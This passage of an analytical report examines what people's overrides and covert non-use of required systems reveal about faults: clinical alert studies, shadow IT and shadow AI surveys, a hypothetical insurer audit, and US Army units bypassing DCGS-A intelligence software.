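The number of overrides falls only from 200 to 105, so a manager who watched the override rate would hardly notice how much their quality had dropped. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, most overrides are justified only if staff are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the test on stored images, clinicians who rejected an AI's diagnosis of ear diseases were right only 32% of the time.

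The calculation assumes that people are as good at spotting the remaining errors as they were at spotting the earlier ones. They may get better at it if a stronger model fails mainly where it lacks information that the person has. Even a model that processes a family's records perfectly can't use what a caller said on the phone unless someone enters it. But people may also get worse at it, because obvious errors are the easiest for engineers to remove. Someone who could spot a textbook priced at $23 million might not notice one priced 4% too high.

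An override can also be worth making when it is probably wrong. If a hotline worker overrides the tool to investigate five families and finds a child in danger in only one of them, few people would want the worker to stop. By the same reasoning, a doctor who dismisses a warning and is right 95% of the time may still be making a mistake if the other 5% of patients could die and checking takes a minute.

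Staff may also be slow to notice an improvement. At the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version of the sepsis model replaced the first as the trigger for alerts. A nurse who had learned from the first version that most alerts were false would have had to keep checking them to discover that the second was better.

### From open overrides to hidden non-use

In nearly all these studies, people overrode the system openly, so applying the results to hidden non-use takes some guesswork. Hidden overrides may be worse because no one reviews them. In Allegheny County, a hotline worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case that the tool had marked as mandatory, which may have stopped some of the poorer overrides. On the other hand, people who risk punishment may bypass a system only when they are sure it is wrong, or when following it would take a lot of time.

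People who hide their non-use may also ignore the system altogether, while the people in these studies mostly chose when to override it. Zalando's managers set only about 7% of its daily prices, and they picked products where they thought they could improve on the algorithm. An employee who never reads the output can't use it even when it would be better than their own judgment. The studies of experts and formulas suggest that a person working alone would often do worse than the system.

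Researchers could test these overrides only because the records showed what the system recommended and what the person did instead. If Zalando's managers had secretly changed prices and recorded them as the algorithm's, the company could not have worked out which overrides to block.

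## Which signs of non-use point to a real fault?

Doctors can be right to override an alert that works properly, as they often are with allergy warnings, so a justified override might not reveal anything to repair. Investigators who want to find faults from non-use therefore have to identify the overrides that a defect caused. The best evidence on how to do this comes from hospital alerts, because researchers have compared staff's stated reasons for dismissing them with the software and the patients' records.

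### Angry comments

Staff at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, could type a comment when they dismissed an alert. The comments were meant for audits, not for reporting faults. A student reviewing dismissed alerts happened to notice that some of the comments were furious. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) then tested whether such comments could help engineers find broken alerts.

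The alerts came from fixed rules, such as "if the patient takes this drug and has had no blood test for a year, suggest one". Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert that a user saw. Aaron and colleagues left out the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. The other 120 had 36,369 comments, from which the researchers randomly sampled up to 50 per rule, or 4,868 in total. One researcher read the sampled comments. If a comment suggested a problem, she compared the alert with the rule's logic and the patient's record. A second researcher reviewed her findings, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

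A rule counted as broken if at least one of its alerts had gone off contrary to the rule's stated logic. It counted as improvable if it was not broken but had failed to account for an important fact in at least one patient's record. Sixty-two rules were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were neither. The 75 malfunctioning rules, broken or improvable, made up 27% of all 282.

The true share was probably higher, because nobody investigated rules with few comments or only harmless ones. But a rule counted as "broken" after one wrong alert, so some of the 62 may have worked properly most of the time.

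### From a complaint to a repair

One of the broken rules concerned digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The rule was supposed to warn doctors if a patient on digoxin had a potassium level below 3.0 or had not had their potassium tested in the past 90 days. Doctors objected that the level was 4.3, or that the patient had been tested.

The investigators found that when the potassium field contained words instead of a number, the rule triggered an alert even if the patient had not had a low reading in the past 90 days. A laboratory may enter "hemolyzed", for example, when red blood cells in the sample have burst and made the measurement unreliable. After engineers repaired the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

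If all the alerts that disappeared were false, just over half of the original alerts were false. But the repaired rule, as Aaron and colleagues describe it, triggers an alert only for a numeric result below 3.0, so it may have stopped reminding doctors about patients with no recent test. Some of the lost alerts may have been useful.

Another rule recommended beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The comments on it included "you are stupid" and "On carvedilol!!!!!!!". The insult showed only that somebody was annoyed, but the comment about carvedilol pointed to a real fault. Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it in a combined class that the rule did not cover.

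A third rule reminded doctors to measure the blood level of cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. Doctors pointed out that some patients were using it only as eye drops, which don't require the test. Engineers excluded eye drops from the rule, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly. The fault was real, but a count of alerts would probably not have revealed it.

### What the comments said mattered more than how many there were

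Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. The first ranked rules by the number of comments per alert. The second ranked them by the share of their comments that matched a list of words, phrases and punctuation suggesting frustration. The third ranked them by the share of their comments that a simple statistical classifier flagged as worth investigating. To train the classifier, a researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and it learned which words and word pairs distinguished the two groups.

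In the table, a faulty rule is one that was broken or could be improved. As with the sepsis models, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Rules ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUROC | A place in the top 20 multiplies the odds of a fault by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.487 | 0.4 |
| Angry wording | 16 | 0.723 | 2.4 |
| Trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 | 3.4 |

The last column follows from the counts. Before any ranking, the odds that a rule was faulty were 75 to 45, or about 1.67 to 1. The top 20 by angry wording contained 16 of the 75 faulty rules and 4 of the 45 sound ones, so a place there multiplied the odds by

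(16/75) ÷ (4/45) = 2.4.

This raised the odds of a fault to 4 to 1, and the probability from 62.5% to 80%. For the number of comments, the same calculation gives (8/75) ÷ (12/45) = 0.4, which lowered the probability to 40%. An engineer who started with the rules that drew the most comments per alert would have found faults less often than one who picked rules at random.

The 0.4 may be partly luck, since the AUROC shows that the number of comments was about as good as guessing over the whole list. The 16 may also be partly luck, because 20 random rules would contain 12 or 13 faulty ones on average. The full ranking by angry wording is stronger evidence. The median faulty rule came about 47th out of 120 and the median sound rule about 98th, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

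More seriously, the comments also influenced which rules the researchers investigated. They might have classed a broken rule as sound if its comments were polite and vague. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the two successful rankings partly predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, so the 2.4 may be too high.

Angry wording would also not be equally useful everywhere, even if the multiplier were the same. If only 10% of a hospital's rules were faulty, multiplying the odds by 2.4 would raise the probability of a fault to 21%. Angry comments would still be a sensible place to start, but about four out of five investigations would find no fault.

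### Why counting comments fails

Many comments about alerts aren't complaints. For *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (2022), Rubins, McCoy and colleagues collected 623,270 override comments at two American health systems between January 2019 and June 2022. They classified a random sample of 200 comments, half from overrides and half from a separate feedback form. Only 19% objected that the alert had gone off inappropriately, while 22% gave a clinical reason for making an exception and 5% were compliments.

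A rule that works well can therefore collect a lot of comments. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a reminder to order flu vaccines. "Patient declined" doesn't suggest a fault, however often doctors type it, but "out of season" might, because perhaps somebody should have switched the reminder off.

A single specific comment can be enough to reveal a real fault. At one of the health systems that Rubins and colleagues studied, an alert warned anaesthetists that a patient had not received a beta blocker before heart surgery. One user wrote that the patient had already had one. The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from this rule's list too, and alerts fell by 97% once engineers added it.

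The feedback form shows how little one can learn from displeasure alone. Users could click a smiling, neutral or frowning face and then explain their choice. At one of the two health systems, they clicked 6,028 times but left only 2,033 explanations. The hospital teams did not investigate frowns without text, because they could not tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole computer system.

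Reading the explanations is manageable for a large hospital group. The team at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) spent about an hour a day on override comments, and sometimes another half-hour checking patients' records. Language models can help. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts, and five experts rated its summaries more complete than those written by two doctors and about as useful. According to one summary, some doctors who dismissed a request for a clotting test were already monitoring the patient with a different test. This could be a gap in the rule, but the model was given only the comments, so someone would still have to check the patients' records.

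### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Aaron and colleagues ranked rules by comments, so they did not test whether a high override rate predicts a fault. The previous section's evidence suggests that a high rate is a poor guide to whether individual overrides are appropriate. A raw count of overrides is also a weak guide, because the alerts with the most overrides are mostly those that appear most often.

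*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in the first half of 2023. The review excluded warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

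One of the eleven reminded doctors to verify which medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Even if they had overridden it only 75% of the time, it would have been near the top of the list. But a rule that goes off ten times a week, always wrongly, would produce about 260 overrides in six months, and nobody looking at totals would notice it.

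A panel of more than thirty experts discussed why staff overrode the eight alerts whose numbers had stayed fairly steady. They blamed the design of three alerts, including a reminder about home medicines that appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. They attributed the overrides of a fourth to overlapping work between doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The other four existed mainly to satisfy regulations, so their high override rates may show only that the hospital had to display reminders that staff rarely needed. The panel relied on the alerts' names, numbers and trends, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of each alert with the patient's record.

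Overrides of the other three alerts rose sharply during the period. One of these alerts warned staff that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and made up almost 10% of all overrides. The panel wasn't familiar with the alert, so Al Wahsh and colleagues asked one group to examine the software and another to discuss the alert with staff at that site.

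The technical group found no error in the logic, and nobody had changed the alert during the period. But around the time of the jump, the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks and begun requiring them only around high-risk patients. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new policy set off the rise.

The discussions also revealed an older problem. The alert was built to help infection-control administrators monitor patients and was later changed to interrupt nurses and doctors. The bedside nurses at this site thought monitoring isolation was not their job. Many of them were new, and their patients and infection rules were more complicated than those at other sites.

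Whether this was a fault depends on the definition. The alert did not have a broken rule in Aaron and colleagues' sense, because it followed its stated logic. Al Wahsh and colleagues use "malfunction" for any undesired output during clinical work, which includes an alert that goes to the wrong person. They recommended showing the alert silently, and only to the administrators. The overrides were a sign of something worth changing, but they were not evidence that the warnings were false. If the patients lacked the right precautions, switching off the alert altogether would have made the hospital less safe.

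### Alert fatigue as a source of false signals

People may also dismiss an alert because they have seen too many others. Researchers have explained alert fatigue as overload, in which people have too little time to separate useful alerts from useless ones, and as desensitisation, in which they respond less to the same alert as it becomes familiar.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on records from 112 primary-care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders, such as suggestions to order a vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated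 an earlier one for the same patient.

These results support overload as the explanation. Desensitisation would make acceptance of a reminder decline over time, but acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline. Six is a small sample, however, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

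Too many alerts can make a good one look faulty. Suppose doctors see three reminders per visit and accept 20% of them, and their hospital then adds two more. If the association that Ancker and colleagues found is causal, each added reminder will cut acceptance by 30%, so acceptance will fall to 20% × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 10%. The override rate of the original three reminders will rise from 80% to about 90% although nobody has changed them, and an engineer who examined only those three would miss the cause.

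Fatigue can also hide a real fault. The clinicians in New York accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings. If staff dismiss 99% of the alerts from a faulty rule and 98% of those from a sound one, an override raises the estimated odds that the rule is faulty by only about 1%. A rule could break completely without visibly changing how often people override it.

How a hospital displays its warnings also matters. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, a review of drug-safety alerts, describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted the most severe drug-interaction warnings 100% of the time at the hospital that graded warnings by severity, and 34% of the time at the one that did not. The 100% rate may mean that the software didn't let clinicians refuse. Either way, the difference need not reflect how accurate the warnings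 were.

Even a quick dismissal is hard to interpret. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some recognised alerts by their titles or colours and closed them without reading the rest. But some also said that an alert they closed quickly could still be a useful prompt. A log would record the same fast override whether the doctor had ignored the alert or heeded it.

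### Faults that give people nothing to reject

Non-use can't reveal that an alert has failed to appear. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classifies 68 malfunctions collected from 14 American health care organisations by what caused them, how people discovered them, when they began and what effect they had. The table shows their effects.

| Effect of the malfunction | Cases | What the user could notice |
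|---|---|---|
| The alert appears when it should not | 33 | A mistaken alert |
| The alert does not appear when it should | 18 | Nothing |
| The alert appears at the right time with the wrong text or advice | 14 | A confusing or wrong suggestion |
| The alert slows down the record system | 3 | A delay |

About a quarter of the malfunctions therefore produced no alert to override. The true share may be larger, because users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions and were much more likely to report a mistaken alert than a missing one. People found another 17 by examining how often alerts went off, and only five through override comments.

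The malfunctions often had mundane causes. In 14 cases, someone had designed a rule correctly but made a mistake when building it, such as entering 10 instead of 16 as a minimum age. Another 11 rules had a flawed design. In 10 cases, nobody had updated the rule after a new drug, test or code came into use. Just over half of the malfunctions had existed since the rule was introduced, so looking for a sudden jump in overrides would have missed many of them.

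Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe two silent failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved a rule that suggested an annual thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code and continued to trigger alerts, but new patients did not. The number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A researcher found the fault by accident in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear in a demonstration. By then, the rule had failed to issue an estimated 9,774 alerts.

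The other rule reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by mistake, and left them blank. No child could satisfy a blank condition, so the alert stopped for 850 days. A manager who saw overrides fall to zero might have mistaken this for compliance.

These cases limit what a hospital can conclude when its staff don't complain. But when faults did produce mistaken alerts, users often knew about them, while the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly did not. The problem in those cases was that the information didn't get from users to the people responsible for safety and software.

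### When people give no reasons

Many overrides come without a usable explanation. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Doctors typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of them, and 68% of those comments were nonsense, such as "CCCC", so only about one override in a thousand had a readable comment. The reason doctors most often chose from the menu was "Physician Approved Override", which doesn't help an engineer understand why they overrode the alert.

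A menu of override reasons can also lack an option for saying that the tool was wrong. Researchers tested an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode it 59.6% of the times it appeared. They could choose "other" or one of four specific reasons, such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", but none of the four was that the alert was wrong. Yet *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* reports eight malfunctions in the development and use of the alert. The researchers traced their causes mainly through doctors' feedback and reviews of patients' records.

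Covert non-use is probably even harder to interpret. Someone who pretends to follow a system has a reason not to type an angry comment about it, so the most informative sign in these studies will usually be missing. A manager who discovers the non-use may learn little more from it than from a frowning face with no explanation.

Investigators can still use the location of non-use to decide whom to ask. The overrides of the isolation alert were concentrated at one Mayo Clinic site. Rubins and colleagues describe a similar local problem with an alert that told doctors to assign each patient to a "primary team". A user at a small community hospital complained that the alert was unhelpful. The researchers contacted the user and learned that the hospital was too small to have such teams, so the alert had been going off for every patient there.

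## What unapproved tools show about the required one

An employee who secretly stops using a required tool may never explain why. But if she switches to another program for the same task, an investigator can compare the two and look for what the required tool lacked.

Her new program is shadow IT, which Haag and Eckhardt (2017) define in *Shadow IT* as hardware, software or services that people build, introduce or use for work without the organisation's explicit approval or even its knowledge. When the program is an AI system, people often call it shadow AI.

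### When it counts as covert non-use

Shadow IT is covert non-use only if it secretly replaces a required tool.

| What the employee does | Shadow IT? | Covert non-use? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a personal chatbot for a task that has no required tool | Yes | No |
| Uses the required assistant, then checks its answer with a personal chatbot | Yes | No |
| Uses a personal chatbot and records the work as the required assistant's | Yes | Yes |
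| Does the work by hand and records it as the required assistant's | No | Yes |

Unapproved tools probably replace required ones less often than they supplement them. In a literature review also called *Shadow IT*, Raković, Sakal and colleagues describe shadow IT as existing alongside required systems and mostly handling non-routine tasks that those systems don't cover.

Many people who use shadow IT don't hide it. Haag and Eckhardt point out that managers may ignore it if enforcing the official system would cost more than it is worth. If managers enforce the rule consistently, staff have a reason to hide what they use. Being open may also cost them money. *Shadow IT Use, Outcome Effects, and Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Wood, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants were less likely to award a bonus to an employee who had used shadow IT, even when the employee's results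 were good. But some staff don't realise they have anything to hide. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so.

### What the surveys count

Unapproved AI is common in offices, but the best-known figures give little evidence of whether it replaces required tools. One pair of figures comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops protocols for AI agents. The NANDA team reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. Only 40% of companies said they had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at over 90% reported regularly using personal AI tools for work.

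So in at least half of the companies, workers used personal tools even though the company had no subscription. These workers had no official chatbot to abandon, though some may have had another kind of AI tool. For the companies with a subscription, the figures don't show whether anyone was required to use it, or whether workers used personal tools instead of it or alongside it.

The sample is also weak. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the team collected the 153 questionnaires at industry conferences, where people probably take more interest in AI than most managers do. A company could count towards the 90% even if only a few of its workers used personal tools. Fortune (2025) noted that NANDA might benefit from a finding that current AI tools fall short, but saw no sign that the team had skewed the results. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, objected more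 strongly that all four authors were developing or selling the kind of AI agents they recommended as the remedy.

PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) has a larger sample. In April 2026, Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office professionals in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States. They worked outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of those who had used AI for work, 66% had done so at least once when they believed company policy did not allow it. The title wrongly applies this figure to all office professionals.

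The 66% includes people who broke the rule once, and it doesn't show whether their employers required a different tool. Many of them either didn't hide their AI use or were found out, since 53% received informal feedback about it and 48% faced a warning or other formal consequence. PagerDuty also has an interest in the result because it sells AI products to businesses, and in its press release it urged executives to move staff to "proven platforms."

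PagerDuty also found that 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of company-approved tools, which comes closer to showing that people replaced a required tool. But the approved tool might have been a spreadsheet rather than an AI tool, and it might have been optional.

Two surveys by the research and advisory firm Gartner also come closer, because they cover people whose employers provided AI. The larger survey covered 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries (Gartner, 2026). Among employees with access to company AI tools, 88% also used personal ones for work. In a survey of 574 Australians, Gartner (2026) found that employers expected 38% to use AI in their jobs. Of these, 85% had company tools and 86% also used personal ones. Using both doesn't show that people replaced the company's tools with their own, and someone whose employer only expects "AI use" may meet that expectation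 with a personal chatbot.

These surveys therefore don't measure how often people secretly replace a required AI tool, and neither do figures based on recorded activity. Tech Edition's *Companies struggle to track employees’ use of AI tools at work* reports that a company called Harmonic measured the AI activity of sales and marketing staff and found that only 39% of it went through company-approved tools. The rest may have included many tasks for which employers had approved no tool.

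### Why people adopt shadow systems

Case studies give a better idea of what people want from a substitute. In *Shadow Systems*, Behrens (2009) studied Webfuse, a web-based teaching program that staff in one faculty of Central Queensland University had built. Behrens worked at the university and did 17 initial interviews with users, developers and managers.

One popular Webfuse function uploaded students' results to the university's central record system. Staff who used the central system alone had to read a report line by line to check for failed uploads. The report had no summary, the errors were easy to miss, and some courses had 2,000 results. With Webfuse, a lecturer could upload a spreadsheet in two clicks and see any errors.

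From this comparison, an engineer could work out fairly precisely what to add to the central system. The interviews also revealed a difference in how the two systems' staff responded to users, which a new function would not fix. The upload function existed because an administrator had mentioned her trouble to a Webfuse developer, who offered to add it. A manager responsible for the central system admitted that its users might wait weeks, months or years for a response, or never get one.

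Senior managers knew about Webfuse and some supported it, so it was not covert. It replaced only part of the central system, which still stored the results. Some people saw using Webfuse as a way to defy management, so the conflict over control also affected its use.

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on shadow IT and similar practices. Shortcomings of the official system and a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the organisation each appeared as a cause in 41% of the papers. Employees' motivation and their colleagues' behaviour appeared in 30%, and a loss of power in 4%. These are percentages of papers, so they can't show how many employees had each motive. People may also find it easier to tell a researcher about bad software than about lost power.

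A laboratory experiment suggests that people do not always adopt substitutes because they see faults that others miss. *Are Shadow System Users the Better IS Users?* (Haag, Eckhardt and Bozoyan, 2015) reports that, among participants given a mandatory system, those who also used shadow systems performed better, were more motivated by the work itself, and were more willing to accept excuses for breaking rules. Klotz and colleagues quote Haag and co-authors as finding that users and non-users of shadow systems rated the mandatory system equally useful, and that improving it would probably not stop people from using shadow systems.

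The required system's faults may have had little to do with the choice. Or both groups may have noticed the same faults, but only the more motivated people acted on them. An organisation should therefore also ask the staff who stayed with the required tool about its faults, because they may be putting up with the same trouble.

### Leaks, errors and conflicting records

An unapproved tool can be dangerous even when it does the job better than the required one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of office professionals had entered customer data into public AI tools, and 31% had entered financial information.

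*Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a 2025 study by IBM in which one organisation in five had suffered a data breach due to shadow AI. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Shadow AI may not have caused all the extra cost, because an organisation that loses track of its staff's software may have other security problems.

Unapproved tools also make mistakes harder to catch, because an organisation can't test a program it doesn't know about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) warns that consumer tools and personal accounts make work harder to audit. If a personal chatbot leaves a clause out of a contract summary and the employee files the summary as the approved assistant's work, engineers may spend days looking for the fault in the wrong program.

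Separate systems can also produce conflicting records. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, describes university departments that in effect kept a duplicate set of books in their own accounting programs, which created extra work and often made the data less reliable. Suppose a department's books show £8,000 left in a budget and the central system shows £5,000. The department may have missed a bill, or the central system may not yet have recorded a refund.

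Managers may be too quick to assume that the unofficial record is wrong. In August 2003, senior managers at Central Queensland University ordered parts of Webfuse shut down because they had heard that it showed inaccurate information. Academics who depended on it protested. The information turned out to be accurate, and the person who reported the problem had misunderstood.

### What a substitute adds as evidence

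People who think a machine shouldn't do their work would probably go back to doing it by hand, as many of the workers in WalkMe's survey did for some tasks. People who switch to another program for the same task are still willing to use software for it, as the US Army units that replaced their intelligence software evidently were.

This narrows the possible explanations, but not to one. Suppose 100 employees avoid an approved AI assistant for these reasons:

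- 30 need something it doesn't do.
- 30 don't want AI to do the work.
- 20 are more used to another chatbot.
- 20 don't want managers to read what they type.

Suppose everyone except those who object to AI switches to a personal chatbot. If a manager finds someone using one, the probability that the required assistant lacks something this person needs rises from 30% to 30 out of 70, or about 43%. A manager who assumed that the assistant was at fault would still be wrong more often than right.

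Comparing the two tools can further narrow down why workers avoid the required one. MIT NANDA interviewed a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract-analysis tool. She preferred ChatGPT for drafting because she could keep guiding it until she got what she needed. The firm's tool gave her rigid summaries with few options. The vendor said its tool used the same underlying technology as ChatGPT. If so, replacing the model would not help, and an engineer should look at the instructions and interface the vendor built around it.

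The lawyer still wanted something better than ChatGPT for high-stakes contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated the same mistakes. Copying ChatGPT would therefore not have given her everything she needed. This is a single case, and there is no sign in her account that the firm required the tool or that she hid her choice.

Sometimes the substitute has an obvious extra function. *The Relation of Shadow Systems and ERP Systems*, a study of several cases, describes staff who used their own pricing system alongside the company's central business software. Their system had additional functions for customs and big orders. A developer improving the central software could start with those functions.

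### Familiarity, convenience and avoiding monitoring

People may prefer a program because they already know it. Among PagerDuty's survey respondents who had used AI for work, 89% had brought in an AI tool they had already used in their private lives. MIT NANDA also lists familiarity among the reasons users preferred ChatGPT to company tools, along with better and faster answers. A preference based on habit is weak evidence about the required tool, since staff might have preferred that tool if they had learned it first.

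When employees choose an unapproved tool for convenience, it is harder to tell whether the required one is faulty. Gartner found that employees often used personal AI to save time. A required tool that takes four minutes to open for a three-minute task is faulty even if its answers are excellent, but a delay may also come from a safeguard. Suppose the approved assistant makes users confirm that they have removed customers' names, and a personal chatbot does not. Staff who switch to save time avoid the step that prevents a leak. Comparing the two tools would correctly identify the feature that annoys staff, but removing it could make their work less safe.

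Some people want privacy from their managers. In PagerDuty's survey, a third of those who had used AI for work gave avoiding managers' scrutiny as a reason they might hide their use, while 29% said they would not hide it. The question was about AI use in general, so some of those who cited scrutiny may have worried about seeming to need AI, like the freelancers in Almog's experiment. Someone who wants privacy may switch from an approved tool to a worse one.

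Colleagues can also influence the use of unapproved tools. Haag and Eckhardt give the example of an employee who has no complaint about the official system but joins a team's WhatsApp group under social pressure. In *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers*, Haag and co-authors found that shadow IT users' beliefs about whether other people were breaking the rules influenced their acceptance of justifications. If everyone on a team makes the same complaint about the required tool, they may have all encountered the same fault or picked up the excuse from one another.

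### A team that pastes its work into a personal chatbot

Suppose an insurer requires its claims handlers to summarise every file with an approved AI assistant. An audit finds that one team often pastes files into personal chatbots and puts the results in the box for the assistant's summary. The insurer should first ask which customers' details have left the company, because that is urgent whatever the team's reasons were. It should also ask whether the handlers knew the rule covered this task, since they may have thought the box was for any AI summary.

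The files that handlers paste into the chatbot can indicate why they avoid the required assistant. Suppose they use the assistant for files of up to 30 pages and the chatbot for longer ones. That pattern would suggest that the assistant has trouble with long files, or that the handlers believe it does, because a dislike of monitoring or a general preference for a familiar program would apply to short files too.

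The insurer can test this by removing personal details from 40 short and 40 long files and running them all through both programs. An experienced handler from another team then checks the summaries without knowing which program produced them. The results might look like this:

| Files | Assistant left out an important fact | Chatbot left out an important fact |
|---|---|---|
| 40 short | 3 | 4 |
| 40 long | 14 | 4 |

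An engineer would now have good reason to check how the assistant handles long files, and might find that it reads only the first 30 pages. The handlers would have been right about the fault, but they would still have exposed customers' data.

If the assistant did equally well on long files, the insurer would need to look for another reason why handlers switched to the chatbot. It could time both programs from log-in to finished summary, and ask whether new handlers who learned on the assistant also switched. It could also offer the same chatbot through a secure company account whose logs managers can read. Handlers who moved to that account probably wanted the chatbot itself, while those who kept using personal accounts may have wanted privacy.

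The insurer should also check what the handlers gave up by switching. If the assistant flags possible fraud, it couldn't do so for files it never received. The insurer should run those files through it and investigate the claims it flags. If most of the flags are false, the handlers may have been avoiding useless warnings.

Finally, the insurer has to work out which program wrote the old summaries, so that it doesn't credit the assistant with the chatbot's work.

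## What happened when military units bypassed required systems

In three well-documented American cases, military units bypassed required systems fairly openly, even though soldiers can be court-martialed for disobeying an order and so have more reason than claims handlers to hide it. Their commanders usually knew and often approved, but little of this appeared in the records available to the people who bought and oversaw the systems.

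All three systems were conventional software. The language models that the Pentagon has offered its staff since December 2025, on a platform called GenAI.mil, fail in different ways, so these cases can't show how often troops avoid the models. The cases are better evidence of how leaders interpret avoidance and what testers find when they investigate it.

### The Army's intelligence software

In the early 2010s, the US Army's standard tool for analysing intelligence was the Distributed Common Ground System–Army, or DCGS-A. It collected reports from more than 600 sources, including drones and ground sensors, so that analysts could work out, for example, who was planting roadside bombs. The Army wanted units at every level, from division down to company, to use it, and commanders who preferred a commercial program needed special permission to buy one.

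Army units in Afghanistan often used other software instead of DCGS-A. The Military.com article *Army Units in Afghanistan Slam Intel System* describes a general's internal memo from November 2013 that collected complaints from five units. An engineer brigade reported that upgrades erased its data and that it lost three to five days a month to system problems. The 101st Air Assault Division relied mostly on a commercial mapping program and rarely used DCGS-A's database. Some of the division's soldiers said they spent their time on physical security and Microsoft PowerPoint. Its targeting staff used software from the company Palantir that could show phone calls, fingerprints and bomb reports together on a map. They found it easier to use, and the brigades they worked with already used it.

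Some units reportedly never switched DCGS-A on. Duncan Hunter, a congressman and former Marine, told the Associated Press that when he visited eastern Afghanistan in 2013, he saw the system shut down in a corner under books and papers (Dilanian, 2014, *US Army leaders defend flawed intelligence system*). The Washington Times (2016) also mentions units that left the hardware in a corner, but it doesn't name them and may have been repeating Hunter's story.

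Army leaders disagreed about what this meant. Brigadier General Christopher Ballard, who wrote the 2013 memo, called DCGS-A a "very powerful tool" and recommended more training before deployment. The units had told him that even 80 hours of instruction was not enough, which could mean that the training was poor or the software was too complicated.

Burke, King and Smith, three serving officers, wrote in *Abort, Retry, Fail?* (2013) that analysts were typing data into Excel and PowerPoint to get round DCGS-A, although it could do far more than Palantir. They thought its poor interface was making troops fight without one of their most valuable tools.

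Senior officials mostly resisted the alternative, Palantir. *Is bureaucratic red tape hindering how special ops can do its job?* (Dilanian, 2015) found that six Army special operations units had asked for it within four months, shortly before deploying. The Army had approved two of the requests, both after members of Congress intervened. The Army said its policy was to grant every request, while special operations officials said they were considering each one separately.

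One special forces unit took the special operations version of DCGS only because it came with laptops the unit needed. The unit's intelligence officer wrote in an email that they did not plan to use any of the DCGS programs. A headquarters count of units with the system would have included this one. Someone passed the email to the Associated Press and asked it not to name the writer, for fear of retaliation.

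### Whose account to believe

Many of these stories came from people with something to gain. Palantir and the defence companies behind DCGS both employed lobbyists. Hunter was campaigning to make the Army buy commercial software. Internal Army documents obtained by The Washington Times (2012) implied that contractors had ghost-written some of the requests for Palantir.

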